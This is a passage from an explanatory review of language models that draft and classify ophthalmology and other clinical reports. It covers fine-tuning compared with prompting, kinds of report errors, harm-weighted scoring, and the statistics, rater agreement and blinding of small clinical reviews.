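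The paper also shows how little text scores can mean. The model's reports had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.94, but it recognised only 44% of the unusable scans. The researchers had generated all the reference reports from fixed templates, so even a wrong report shared most of its words with the right one.

### LEME, EYE-Llama and VOLMO

Developers have also trained broader ophthalmology models on published material. Gilson and colleagues built the first version of LEME on Llama 2, and Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They trained it on about 211,000 examples from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and then on nearly 30,000 pairs of better and worse answers. On five tasks, including answering patients' questions and planning treatment, LEME's ROUGE-L score averaged 3.3 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's.

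This is weak evidence that LEME knows more about eyes than GPT-4o. GPT-4o generated the training examples and helped grade the answers, and a small difference in word overlap may only reflect style. Two ophthalmologists also rated how LEME, Llama 3 and human experts answered 39 patient questions, but this comparison did not include GPT-4o. LEME scored 4.67 for factual accuracy on a five-point scale, compared with 4.12 for Llama 3 and 4.73 for the experts. The ratings therefore support the narrower claim that specialised training improved Llama 3.

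A specialised model can quickly fall behind newer general models. Kim and colleagues tested EYE-Llama, an earlier eye model based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on extracting visual acuity without further training. Its F1 was 0.03, compared with 0.48 for the general Llama 3. Because Llama 3 was newer and ten times as large, the result shows that specialised training may not make up for an older, smaller base model, but not that the training did harm.

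VOLMO is a model with 2 billion parameters that reads images. Qin, Chung and colleagues (*VOLMO*, 2026) trained it on about 87,000 captioned images from eye journals, 27,000 labelled images and 913 case reports. It had an average F1 of 0.87 in tests for 12 eye conditions and signs, compared with 0.62 for MedGemma-27B, a general medical model more than ten times its size.

But the test images came from the same public collections as VOLMO's labelled training images, which gave VOLMO an advantage. On photographs from UK Biobank, a separate health study, VOLMO's F1 was 0.65 for macular degeneration and 0.50 for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes). The smaller MedGemma-4B also scored slightly higher than VOLMO on diabetic retinopathy in the main test (0.94 against 0.92). Qin and colleagues didn't test any GPT models, so their results can't show whether VOLMO beats the strongest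 general models.

### Written reports and examples in the prompt

*Large language models for structured cardiovascular data extraction* (van der Loo, van der Valk and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison, because the researchers tested the same general model with and without fine-tuning. They collected 2,000 Dutch reports from one hospital, half on X-ray examinations of the heart's arteries and half on heart ultrasounds. Two experts labelled every report. The researchers used 70% of each set for training or refining the prompts, and tested on the rest. They also tried smaller models that a hospital can run on its own computers.

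The table shows accuracy for three labels. The culprit vessel is the artery responsible for the patient's heart problem, and the left ventricle is the heart's main pumping chamber. The last column gives the average sensitivity across grades of aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), with each grade counting equally, however rare.

| Model | Culprit vessel | Left ventricle function | Aortic stenosis | Aortic stenosis, average sensitivity |
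|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 87.0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 76.1% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 85.6% |
| Small local model, fine-tuned | 63.4% | 98.4% | 90.7% | 21.9% |
| Phi-4 (local), prompt only | 52.2% | 72.7% | 86.6% | 79.1% |

Van der Loo and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o improved performance by 11 percentage points on the culprit vessel, the hardest label. They found no significant difference between fine-tuning and a good prompt on most other labels, and the prompt did better on one rare valve problem. A hospital may therefore gain a lot from fine-tuning on 700 labelled reports if its task is difficult, but little if it only wants to sort reports into simple categories.

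The small fine-tuned model classified every aortic valve as having no dysfunction. Because most valves were normal, it was still more accurate for aortic stenosis than Phi-4, which identified many more of the abnormal ones.

Examples can also go directly into the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Cardoso-Teixeira and colleagues gave their five systems 957 labelled referral letters this way, then had them sort the other 3,831. Average accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.4%, and the best system, ChatGPT 5.1, improved from 71.5% to 78.0%. Several systems exceeded 90% on common categories such as diabetic screening, but all remained weak on rare ones, including sudden loss of vision, which can be an emergency.

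The examples also made the answers more consistent. ChatGPT-4o gave the same category in all three runs for 93.8% of the letters, up from 72.0%. But it classified only 73.9% correctly in its worst run, so it must have put at least 19.9% of the letters in the same wrong category all three times, and repeating the question would not have exposed those errors.

The Portuguese study shows that a hospital can get some of the benefit of labelled examples without training a model. Cardoso-Teixeira and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the systems, so the study can't show whether prompting works as well as fine-tuning.

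### Outdated comparisons

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is the main general model in the RetinaVLM, LEME and heart-report comparisons. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) lists much newer ones, including Gemini 3.5 from May 2026 and GPT-5.6 from July 2026. Research on eye reports has been slow to test newer models. In October 2026, Zaidi and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and left newer models to future work.

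ChatGPT-4o's 24 faulty reports out of 28 are therefore poor evidence of how a current model would handle the same scans. The gap between general and specialised models may well have narrowed or closed. But the specialised models are old too, since both RetinaVLM and LEME use Llama 3. Developers could repeat their training with a better base model. A fair comparison would test a current general model, with the clinic's guidelines and some examples in its prompt, against a current model fine-tuned on the same examples.

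### Privacy, cost and control

A hospital may prefer a model it can download and run itself, even if it is no more accurate, because that keeps patient data on its own computers. Using GPT-4o means sending reports to an outside company's servers, even after fine-tuning. The model that van der Loo and colleagues fine-tuned stayed with OpenAI, and they had no access to its parameters. A model that the hospital runs itself can be a general one, so privacy alone is no reason to fine-tune.

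Fine-tuning may still be worthwhile for local models because they tend to start out weaker. In the heart study, the small fine-tuned model was more accurate than the prompted Phi-4 on both the culprit vessel and the left ventricle, though it failed on rare valve disease. Training also creates a privacy risk. Given how much patient information Li and colleagues recovered from their model, a hospital should be wary of sharing a model trained on its records and should protect it as carefully as the records themselves.

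Fine-tuned models can be trained and run on modest hardware. Jalili and colleagues trained their model on a single graphics processor, and VOLMO can run on a laptop with 8 to 16 GB of memory. Expert time is often harder to find. In the heart study, two experts each labelled all 2,000 reports twice. Van der Loo and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o cost substantially more than writing prompts for it. However, prompts with hundreds of examples require more computation per request, because the model has to process all the examples again each time.

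A local model also stays the same until the hospital changes it, so the version in use is the one the staff tested. Online services don't always allow this. Perplexity Pro, one of the five systems in the Portuguese study, chose between several underlying models, and the researchers could neither select one nor find out which had answered. But to benefit from a better base model, a hospital with a local model has to repeat both the training and the tests.

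## What errors do drafted and classified reports contain?

General and fine-tuned models make the same kinds of mistakes. An overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish mistakes that could cause a patient to lose their sight from those that change nothing. The table gives an invented example of each kind of mistake. The last two kinds apply to models that classify scans or reports.

| Error | What happens | Example |
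|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The output contains something the input does not support | "Fluid under the retina" for a dry retina |
| Omission | The output leaves out a relevant finding | A report on a torn retina does not mention the tear |
| Laterality error | The output assigns a finding to the wrong eye | "Macular hole OS" when the hole is in the right eye |
| Wrong number or unit | The output changes a measurement | An eye pressure of 12 mmHg becomes 21 mmHg |
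| Lost negation | An absent finding becomes a present one | "No haemorrhage" becomes "haemorrhage" |
| Wrong location or grade | The finding is real, but its place or severity is wrong | A scar beside the macula becomes a scar at its centre |
| Unsupported diagnosis | The impression does not follow from the findings | "Glaucoma" after a normal scan and a full visual field |
| Unwarranted certainty | A possibility becomes a fact | "Possible early glaucoma" becomes "glaucoma" |
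| Neighbouring grades | The classifier picks the grade next to the right one | Moderate diabetic retinopathy becomes severe |
| Defaulting to the commonest class | The classifier gives its most frequent answer to an unusual case | A rare tumour becomes "normal" |

These categories overlap. A report that places a detachment in the wrong eye also omits it from the diseased eye and fabricates one in the healthy eye, so one researcher can count one error where another counts two.

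### How the errors arise

Because language models pick each next piece of text partly at random, small chances of error add up. If a report's meaning depends on ten words, such as "left", "no" and "severe", and the model gives the right word a probability of 98% each time, the chance of at least one wrong word is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Developers can make the model always pick the most likely piece, but that piece can still be wrong. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used GPT-4 at such a setting to write notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations. Doctors still found unsupported statements in 191 of 12,999 sentences, including 82 that were plain fabrications and 56 that negated a relevant fact.

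Stock phrases in the training reports cause other errors. Eye doctors often write that fluid has decreased since the last visit, and a model trained on such reports may produce the phrase even when it receives only today's scan. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), a study of X-ray reports, clinicians found unsupported comparisons with earlier examinations in 8 of 22 cases and wrong locations or sides in 3. The sample is small, but the unsupported comparisons are worrying for eye clinics, where "stable since last visit" can be a reason to postpone an injection.

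Left and right are difficult for models because the two words appear about equally often in the same kinds of sentence, so only the input can show which is correct. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23% to 25% for four models that summarised reports on removing clots from the brain's arteries. A wrong side accounted for 45% of the hallucinations. The researchers suspect that models combine terms incorrectly because these reports often repeat sides and vessel names.

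Models also make errors about position within the eye. *EH-Benchmark Ophthalmic Hallucination Benchmark and Agent-Driven Top-Down Traceable Reasoning Workflow* (2025) attributes these errors to models' weak spatial reasoning and to ambiguous reference points. For example, the "nasal" side, nearest the nose, is on the right in a photograph of the right eye and on the left in one of the left eye, so a model can't learn a fixed position for it.

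Some omissions begin before the model processes the image. *Slit Lamp Report Generation and Question Answering* shrank each photograph from 2,048 × 1,536 pixels to 224 × 224, which leaves under 2% of the pixels and reduces a spot nine pixels wide to about one. This probably contributed to its model's trouble with small conjunctival concretions, chalky deposits on the inside of the eyelid. The model also had difficulty with corneal disease when the photographer had focused on another part of the eye. Models also miss signs that are visible in the image. ChatGPT-4o, which often fabricated fluid under the retina, also missed two signs of late macular degeneration in every relevant scan that Holland and colleagues tested.

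Unbalanced training data push a model towards common answers. The slit-lamp model was trained on routine health checks of mostly older people, many of whom had cataracts. It found 80% of age-related cataracts, but it also reported a cataract in 40% of the people who didn't have one. For conjunctivitis, which was much rarer, it was 90% accurate but found only 14% of cases.

Some training sets contain far more diseased eyes than healthy ones, and a model trained on them can mistake healthy eyes for diseased ones. In *OBUSight*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on eye ultrasound scans from a hospital where nearly every patient had an eye condition. The training set had 3,962 reports of staphyloma, a bulge in the back wall of the eye, and only 138 of normal eyes. They trained the model more often on rare classes to compensate, but it still mistook normal eyes for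 staphyloma.

Models can confuse neighbouring grades of diabetic retinopathy because the disease worsens gradually. Doctors divide it into grades at agreed thresholds, so two eyes on either side of a threshold can look almost identical. The usual training method for classifiers also ignores the size of a mistake, because the penalty depends only on the probability the model gives the correct grade, not on which wrong grade it favours. A one-grade mistake can still matter a great deal if treatment starts at the threshold between the two grades.

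A model can also write plausible statements that contradict each other. The slit-lamp model diagnosed an age-related cataract in an eye that it also described as having an artificial lens. Surgeons remove the clouded natural lens when they implant an artificial one, so the statements can't both be true. When the researchers used Llama 2 to answer questions about the reports, it described artificial lenses in both eyes as "binocular intraocular lens syndrome", a condition that doesn't exist.

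A model is likely to express unwarranted certainty when its training reports contain only firm diagnoses, as in the Ophtha-LLaMA2 study, but general models have this problem too. In *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4 on questions from an ophthalmology course. In one case, the model settled on a diagnosis of raised pressure around the brain with no known cause and recommended a drug, although the patient first needed a brain scan to rule out a potentially fatal clot.

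### Measured rates in eye reports

Specialists have rated reports from three systems that were trained on eye images. The table shows the share of reports in each category.

| Study | What the raters judged | Best category | Middle | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FFA-GPT* | Incorrect content | 68.3% (none) | 25.7% (minor) | 6.0% (significant) |
| *FFA-GPT* | Missing content | 62.3% (none) | 31.0% (minor) | 6.7% (significant) |
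| *Slit Lamp Report Generation and Question Answering* | Correctness and completeness together | 64% (fully good) | 29% (acceptable) | 7% (deficient) |
| Liu and colleagues | Agreement with the images and original report | 74.5% (usable with at most minor changes) | 15.5% | 10.0% (discarded) |

In the FFA-GPT study, raters compared 100 drafts with the original angiography reports. Most of the incorrect content concerned dye patterns or complex lesions, such as a mass in the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina. Minor omissions included extremely small lesions. Significant omissions came mainly from unclear images.

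Among the 100 slit-lamp reports, the poor ones mostly involved conditions that are rare in health checks, such as eyelashes that grow towards the eye, or signs that are hard to see in a photograph.

Two sonographers rated 200 OBUSight ultrasound reports from 1 to 5. Most of the reports they would have discarded described a staphyloma in a normal eye. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the characteristic bulge was absent in some cases, but the shortage of normal eyes in the training set probably contributed too. Reports on foreign bodies inside the eye, which had only 31 training examples, averaged 2.69, compared with 4.03 overall.

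OBUSight's 74.5% includes reports that need minor changes. Of the slit-lamp system's reports, 64% were fully good and 93% were at least acceptable. The order of the two systems therefore depends on the category used, so the table does not show that OBUSight is the best of the three.

FFA-GPT's figures are hard to compare with either, because the researchers reported the rates of wrong and missing content separately. The share of its reports free of both could be anywhere from 30.6%, if no report had both kinds of error, to 62.3%, if the two overlapped as much as possible.

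The rated sample must also have contained a much larger share of normal eyes than OBUSight's main test set. Only 1.6% of the eyes in the main test set were normal, or about three in 200, whereas most of the 20 or so discarded reports were on normal eyes. The model would therefore probably produce fewer useless reports in its own hospital, and far more in a screening programme where most eyes are healthy.

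Raters also apply different standards. The slit-lamp raters accepted some diagnoses of mild cataract even when the lens looked normal in the photographs, reasoning that an ophthalmologist would also find the distinction hard. A stricter panel could have counted these diagnoses as fabrications.

Raters can also be mistaken. Chen and colleagues cite, as an example of faulty reasoning, a model's explanation that a thin cornea makes pressure readings too low and so leads to underestimation of the true pressure. They state that the word should have been "overestimation", but a reading that is too low underestimates the true value, so the explanation seems to have been correct.

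Error rates also depend heavily on the unit of counting. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate matches the per-sentence rate in Asgari and colleagues' study, which found 191 unsupported sentences across 450 notes, or about 42 per 100 notes.

Errors also depend on the task. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) tested a model that only had to rearrange existing reports into templates. Junior doctors found unsupported content in 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. Among the 100 outputs with the lowest similarity scores, the main problem was incomplete copying in 63 and fabrication in only 4. A low fabrication rate on this task does not show that a model can safely describe an image.

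### Weighting errors by harm

Counting errors can be badly misleading because it treats them all alike. For example, an invented report might read "Right eye: retinal detachment, small vitreous haemorrhage. Left eye: normal." The retina has come away from the back of the right eye, and there is some blood in the gel that fills the eye. A detachment can destroy central vision within days, so the patient needs surgery urgently. Three drafts with one error each would get the same count, even if one swapped the eyes, one left out the detachment, and one called the haemorrhage "tiny" instead of "small".

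The draft with the wrong eye gets a perfect recall score on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, because it contains the same words as the reference in a different order. The harmless change of adjective lowers the score by a tenth.

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, developed a method for chest X-ray reports that takes severity into account. Each abnormal finding has a weight *w* of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it requires action but is not urgent, 0.25 if it requires no action, and 0 if it is harmless and expected. A missing finding earns no credit, and a fabricated one loses its weight. If the draft includes the finding but gets one important detail wrong, such as the side, the credit is:

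*w* × *w* / (*w* + 0.5)

The score is the total credit, minus the weight of any fabricated findings, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference report. If the detachment has a weight of 1 and the haemorrhage 0.5, that total weight is 1.5. The three drafts then score as follows:

| Mistake | ROUGE-1 recall | Calculation with severity weights | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong eye | 1.00 | (0.67 + 0.25) / 1.5 | 0.61 |
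| Missed detachment | 0.80 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.33 |
| "Tiny" for "small" | 0.90 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 1.00 |

The weighted scores are much closer to what a doctor would care about. But the rule for findings reported on the wrong side comes from chest X-rays and may be too lenient for eyes. If a clinic scored each eye separately, the swap would count as two omissions in the right eye and two fabrications in the left. Under the formula that Baharoon and colleagues use for negative results, the score would fall to −0.60, well below that of the missed detachment.

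Errors in describing severity can also matter clinically. *ReEvalMed* (2025) gives the example of an enlarged heart, where changing "mildly" to "severely" makes a clinical difference but changing "severe" to "moderate-to-severe" does not.

The harm an error does also depends on whether someone notices it in time. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted a method for anticipating failures so that reviewers could use it on AI-written hospital summaries. Their panel listed 14 kinds of failure, with five-point scales for severity, frequency and detectability. Reviewers who applied the method to 36 summaries agreed well on severity and detectability.

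An eye clinic could use a simpler scale with three scores that it multiplies together:

| Points | Likely harm if nobody corrects the error | Time before harm occurs | Discovery in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience or an extra visit | Months | Likely |
| 2 | Unnecessary treatment or temporary loss of vision | Weeks | Uncertain |
| 3 | Permanent loss of sight, or death | Hours or days | Unlikely |

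Harmless errors, such as the wrong adjective, score 0. The missed detachment scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 if the clinic relies on the report to decide who needs to see a doctor. Naming the wrong eye scores 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, because the patient will probably complain about the other eye and the surgeon will examine both before operating.

A swap can be harder to notice when a patient has macular degeneration in both eyes but only one is leaking, because neither the patient nor the nurse may have any reason to question the report. The score is then 3 × 2 × 3 = 18. These scores are only a rough guide to priorities, and 18 isn't exactly twice as bad as 9. Multiplication can also make a blinding error look moderate if someone is likely to catch it, so a clinic should separately list every error that scores 3 for harm.

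Which type of error seems most important depends on whether we compare the proportion of errors that are major or the number. Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Unsupported sentences were more likely to be major errors than omissions were (44% compared with 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they produced more major errors in total (286 compared with 84).

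The three eye studies provide little of the information needed for such a scale. The *FFA-GPT* raters assessed possible harm only in 100 answers that a second model gave to questions about the reports. They judged 93.7% of these answers harmless, but two could have caused severe harm. One recommended the wrong hormone therapy for a disease in which fluid collects under the retina, and the other recommended an unreliable home light treatment for a blocked retinal vein.

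### Errors in human reports

Doctors make many of the same mistakes. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) checked 10,000 X-ray reports from three hospitals in Taiwan and found wrong-side errors in 120 (1.2%). The true rate is probably higher, because the study compared the reports with the doctors' orders and not with the images. The rate was 1.47% when a report could combine several examinations and 0.57% when it did not. Eye reports often cover both eyes on one page, so they may be prone to the same error.

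Repeated checks can make wrong-side errors much rarer. *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system* recorded seven wrong-side errors or near misses in 18,762 checks at eye operations (about 0.04%). This gives an idea of the standard patients can expect by the time they reach the operating theatre, though it isn't a rate for written reports.

Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that doctors' consultation notes contain one error and four omissions each. In their own experiments, GPT-4 averaged about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions per note, and its best versions did better. Clinicians writing notes from the same kind of transcript made slightly more unsupported statements than the model but left out less. These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, since the researchers worked for a company that develops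 such software and refined their prompts on the same consultations they used for testing.

Liu and colleagues tested their ultrasound model and two ophthalmologists on the same 200 cases. The model diagnosed 78% correctly and the ophthalmologists 71% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the ophthalmologists had only still images. They would probably make fewer mistakes in their own clinics, where they could move the probe around and would know the patient's history.

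The three eye studies used the doctors' original reports as the reference and did not have raters score them in the same way as the model's drafts, so they could not show how often the original reports were wrong. The study by Holland and colleagues avoided this problem by using blind ratings, and the senior ophthalmologists did not judge all of their junior colleagues' reports correct either.

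## How much can a small clinical review prove?

Most error rates for drafted eye reports come from a few doctors reading 100 or 200 drafts. A review of that size can show that a model often makes mistakes, but not that serious mistakes are rare, because a rare error may not turn up in the sample. The result also depends on who the reviewers are, what they compare the drafts with and which cases they read.

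### The Freiburg study

Arens and colleagues ran one of the larger reviews, at the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany. They had fine-tuned Curie, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, to write the closing summary of an eye-clinic letter from the patient's history, diagnoses and findings in the rest of the letter. The training cost about €500, and a junior and a senior doctor had checked each of the roughly 60,000 training letters. OpenAI has since withdrawn Curie, so the study is now more useful as an example of how to test a model than as evidence about current ones.

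In the first test, from March to early September 2023, physicians read the model's summaries of real, anonymised cases and gave each a single grade.

| Grade | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 94 | 12.2% |
| Helpful | 290 | 37.7% |
| Neutral | 161 | 20.9% |
| No evaluation | 30 | 3.9% |
| Disturbing | 194 | 25.2% |

Of the 769 ratings, 49.9% were "helpful" or "excellent", and a quarter were "disturbing". The physicians used a separate rating tool and were not writing letters for their own patients, although Arens and colleagues call this a real-world evaluation. The researchers collected no personal data about the raters, so readers can't tell whether the ratings came from many doctors or mostly from a few.

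The average rating was 1.08 on a scale from −1 (disturbing) to 3 (excellent). This is almost exactly neutral, although the paper equates it with "helpful", because the counts produce that average only if "neutral" is worth 1, "helpful" 2 and "no evaluation" 0. Leaving out the missing ratings and spacing the other four grades evenly would have raised the average from 0.08 to 0.38 of a step above neutral. Neither average shows that a quarter of the ratings were "disturbing", the worst grade.

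A single grade also can't distinguish a wrong diagnosis from clumsy wording. In a second test, four physicians with between one and more than 20 years of experience rated summaries on four separate statements. The published table is easy to misread because its percentages are calculated by column. For example, it gives 29.9% for the lowest grade on medical correctness because 32 of the 107 lowest grades were for that statement. Of the 186 ratings of medical correctness, 32 (17%) were the lowest grade. The table below recalculates the results by row.

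| Statement | Disagree | Partly agree | Mostly agree | Completely agree | Lower two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medically correct | 32 | 48 | 63 | 43 | 80 of 186 (43%) |
| Formally correct | 12 | 8 | 48 | 118 | 20 of 186 (11%) |
| Useful | 33 | 47 | 67 | 38 | 80 of 185 (43%) |
| Saves time | 30 | 44 | 57 | 55 | 74 of 186 (40%) |

In 43% of the ratings, the physician considered the summary medically incorrect or only partly correct. Form scored much better, with 89% of ratings in the upper two grades. Arens and colleagues tested whether the ratings differed from the middle of the scale and found no significant difference for medical correctness (*p* = 0.08). But that test only assesses whether a typical summary is better than middling, and a clinic needs to know how often a summary is wrong enough to harm someone. The ratings also don't show whether "partly correct" meant a missing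 detail or the wrong treatment.

### The estimated time saving

Arens and colleagues also report that the model saved nearly a minute per summary. Physicians took an average of 54 seconds to correct each of 69 model-written summaries, compared with an estimated 110 seconds to write one themselves. The researchers timed the corrections but estimated the writing time by dividing the length of the original summary by the physician's typing speed. Including the time a doctor spends thinking would increase the saving, but some doctors may dictate or paste in standard phrases instead of typing every word, which would reduce it.

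The original summaries were also longer, averaging 501 characters against 352 for the corrected versions. At the same typing speed, a physician would need about 77 seconds to type 352 characters, which reduces the saving from 55 seconds to about 23. More than half of the apparent saving therefore came from writing less. For a doctor who writes 20 letters a day, the saving would fall from about 18 minutes to about 8. Arens and colleagues see the shorter texts as more focused, but they also point out that the original writers may have known things that were not in the rest of the letter.

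The quickest correction took 0.77 seconds, too little time to read even the shortest of the model's summaries (125 characters). The physicians were also asked to bring each text up to the standard of a human-written version, and no such version would exist in everyday use.

### What 100 reports can show

A sample gives only an estimate of a model's true error rate. Researchers usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would include the true rate.

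The case of no errors at all is the easiest to work out. If a model makes a serious error in 3% of reports, the chance that 100 random reports contain none is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A clean sample of 100 therefore can't rule out an error rate of nearly 3%. At a clinic that produces 10,000 reports a year, that would mean up to 300 serious errors. A handy approximation, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of reports to give the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

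| Reports without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule of three also applies to the privacy check in the Freiburg study. Before sending the anonymised letters to OpenAI, the hospital had two experts check 300 of them for personal details. They found none, but up to 1% of the letters, or about 600 of the 60,000, could still have contained such details.

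When reviewers do find errors, the confidence interval extends both above and below the observed rate. The 7 deficient reports in 100 in the slit-lamp study are compatible with a true rate from 3.4% to 13.7%. A second model with 12 deficient reports in 100 could easily be just as good. In Freiburg, 80 of 186 ratings were unfavourable, which gives an interval of 36% to 50%. That is wide, but even the lower end is far too high for anyone to use the summaries unchecked.

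Comparing a model with doctors takes even more reports. If doctors make a serious error in 1% of reports and a model does in 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 reports from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Sensitivity is especially hard to measure because only diseased cases count towards it. If researchers expect a sensitivity of 95% and want to know it to within 5 percentage points, the usual formula gives:

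1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² ≈ 73 diseased cases

If 2% of patients have the disease, finding 73 cases would take about 3,650 reports. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 points would take 457 cases, or nearly 23,000 reports. The formula also slightly understates the uncertainty when sensitivity is close to 100%. If the model finds 69 of the 73 cases, a more accurate method gives an interval of 87% to 98%, so the true sensitivity could be 8 points below the observed 95%.

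### Two eyes and one patient

These calculations assume that the reports are independent. Reports on a patient's two eyes are not, because many diseases affect both eyes, and cloudy lenses or an unsteady gaze can spoil both scans. If a model misreads one eye, it is more likely to misread the other. Reports from repeated visits by the same patient are not independent either.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of reports by the design effect:

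design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of reports per patient, and *ρ* measures how similar results are within a patient, from 0 (no more alike than results from different patients) to 1 (identical). If 100 reports cover both eyes of 50 patients and *ρ* is 0.6, the design effect is 1.6 and the sample is worth about 62 independent reports. If reviewers found no errors in that sample, the true error rate could still plausibly be nearly 5%, compared with 3% for 100 independent reports. If the 100 reports come from ten patients with ten visits each and *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth only 18 independent reports, and the highest plausible rate is about 15%.

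Clustering is common in eye research. For example, Liu, Zhang and colleagues' study of artificial lenses counted 146 eyes from 74 patients. In Freiburg, more than one physician rated many of the letters, so the 186 ratings of medical correctness came from about 86 letters. If the correlation between ratings of the same letter (*ρ*) is 0.5, the interval for the 43% widens from 36–50% to 34–52%.

Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly choosing one eye and one visit per patient. They can also keep all the reports and calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly drawing patients from the sample, keeping each patient's reports together. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used the second method for clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They had created several test notes from each consultation, so they drew whole consultations instead of individual notes.

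### How far reviewers agree

Two doctors often give the same report different marks. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each read 100 reports, and each calls 90 acceptable and 10 faulty. They agree on 82 acceptable reports and 2 faulty ones, an observed agreement of 84%. But two people who each labeled 10 reports faulty at random would agree on 82% of reports on average. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Despite their 84% agreement, the doctors both flagged only 2 of the 18 reports that at least one of them called faulty.

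The same percentage can also mean much better agreement. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) had a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee check 640 language model answers to questions about eyes. The two doctors agreed on accuracy for 83.8% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.66. Kappa was high because the researchers had deliberately included many faulty answers, so the agreement expected by chance was only about 50%. The doctors' kappa for the completeness of the answers was lower, at 0.57.

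When doctors disagree widely, a study's result can depend on which ones the researchers asked. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians assigned 30 invented patients to three levels of heart risk. Their agreement with an agreed standard, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Eye doctors have also differed widely. In *Clinical Validation of Medical-based Large Language Model Chatbots on Ophthalmic Patient Queries*, Tan, Elangovan and colleagues (2026) asked three ophthalmologists to rate four small medical models' answers to 180 patient questions from 1 to 5. One model averaged 4.04 from the trainee but 2.71 from the most senior doctor. A study with only one of these raters could have presented the model as good or mediocre, depending on which rater it used.

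Arens and colleagues pooled their four physicians' ratings, so the 43% could reflect doubts all four shared or one physician's strict standards. Reporting each physician's results, along with kappa, would have shown which.

Clear definitions can improve agreement between graders. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of clinical details without a common standard, kappa was 0.18. It was 0.66 when two models used written rules for each grade. The second comparison involved different models and more details, so the rules may not explain the whole increase. But two clinicians who later applied the same rules to 32 findings matched the existing grade 25 times and were never more than one grade away.

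### Blinding and reviewers who are also authors

Reviewers who know that a machine wrote a report may look harder for mistakes, or forgive them because they expected worse. Researchers can prevent this by mixing human and machine reports in random order and hiding who wrote which, as Holland and colleagues did for OCT reports. Including human reports also shows how they score under the same rules. In Freiburg, the physicians rated only the model's summaries. The model's 57% for medical correctness would look worse if their colleagues' summaries had scored 95% than if they had scored 75%.

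Blinding can fail if the style of a text reveals who or what wrote it. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from experts who compared pairs of German discharge summaries. The experts agreed almost perfectly on which one was human-written (0.93 on a scale similar to kappa). The Freiburg model's summaries were on average a third shorter than the originals, so length alone might have revealed which ones the model wrote.

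Another risk is that the reviewers have a stake in the result. All three ophthalmologists who rated the answers for Tan and colleagues were also authors of the paper. In Bulla and colleagues' study, the senior ophthalmologist was the first author and had written the reference answers. This doesn't necessarily make the ratings too generous. Bulla gave lower marks than the trainee on all three measures, and the senior author in Tan and colleagues' study was the strictest of the three raters. But outside reviewers would also avoid subtler effects that readers can't check for, such as an author recognising an answer and already knowing how to interpret it.

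### One doctor's report as the standard

Many studies treat the report in the patient's file as the correct answer. If the doctor was wrong in 50 of 1,000 reports, a perfect model would score 95%, while a model that matched the doctor on every report, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Such a study therefore can't show that a model is better than the doctor.

Fox and colleagues checked how reliable clinician-written notes are as a reference standard in general medicine. They compared 98 notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. The notes averaged 10.7 such differences in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. More than half of the differences in the first collection were missing facts. In others, a tentative diagnosis became a firm one, such as a possible bruise written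 down as definite. The test was strict, since a doctor can have good reasons to leave something out of a short note. Even so, researchers who score a model against notes like these will penalise it for including true facts that the doctor omitted.

A panel that examines the original scans gives a better standard, especially if its members first judge them independently. But it is much more expensive, which is one reason clinical reviews stay small.

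### Selected cases

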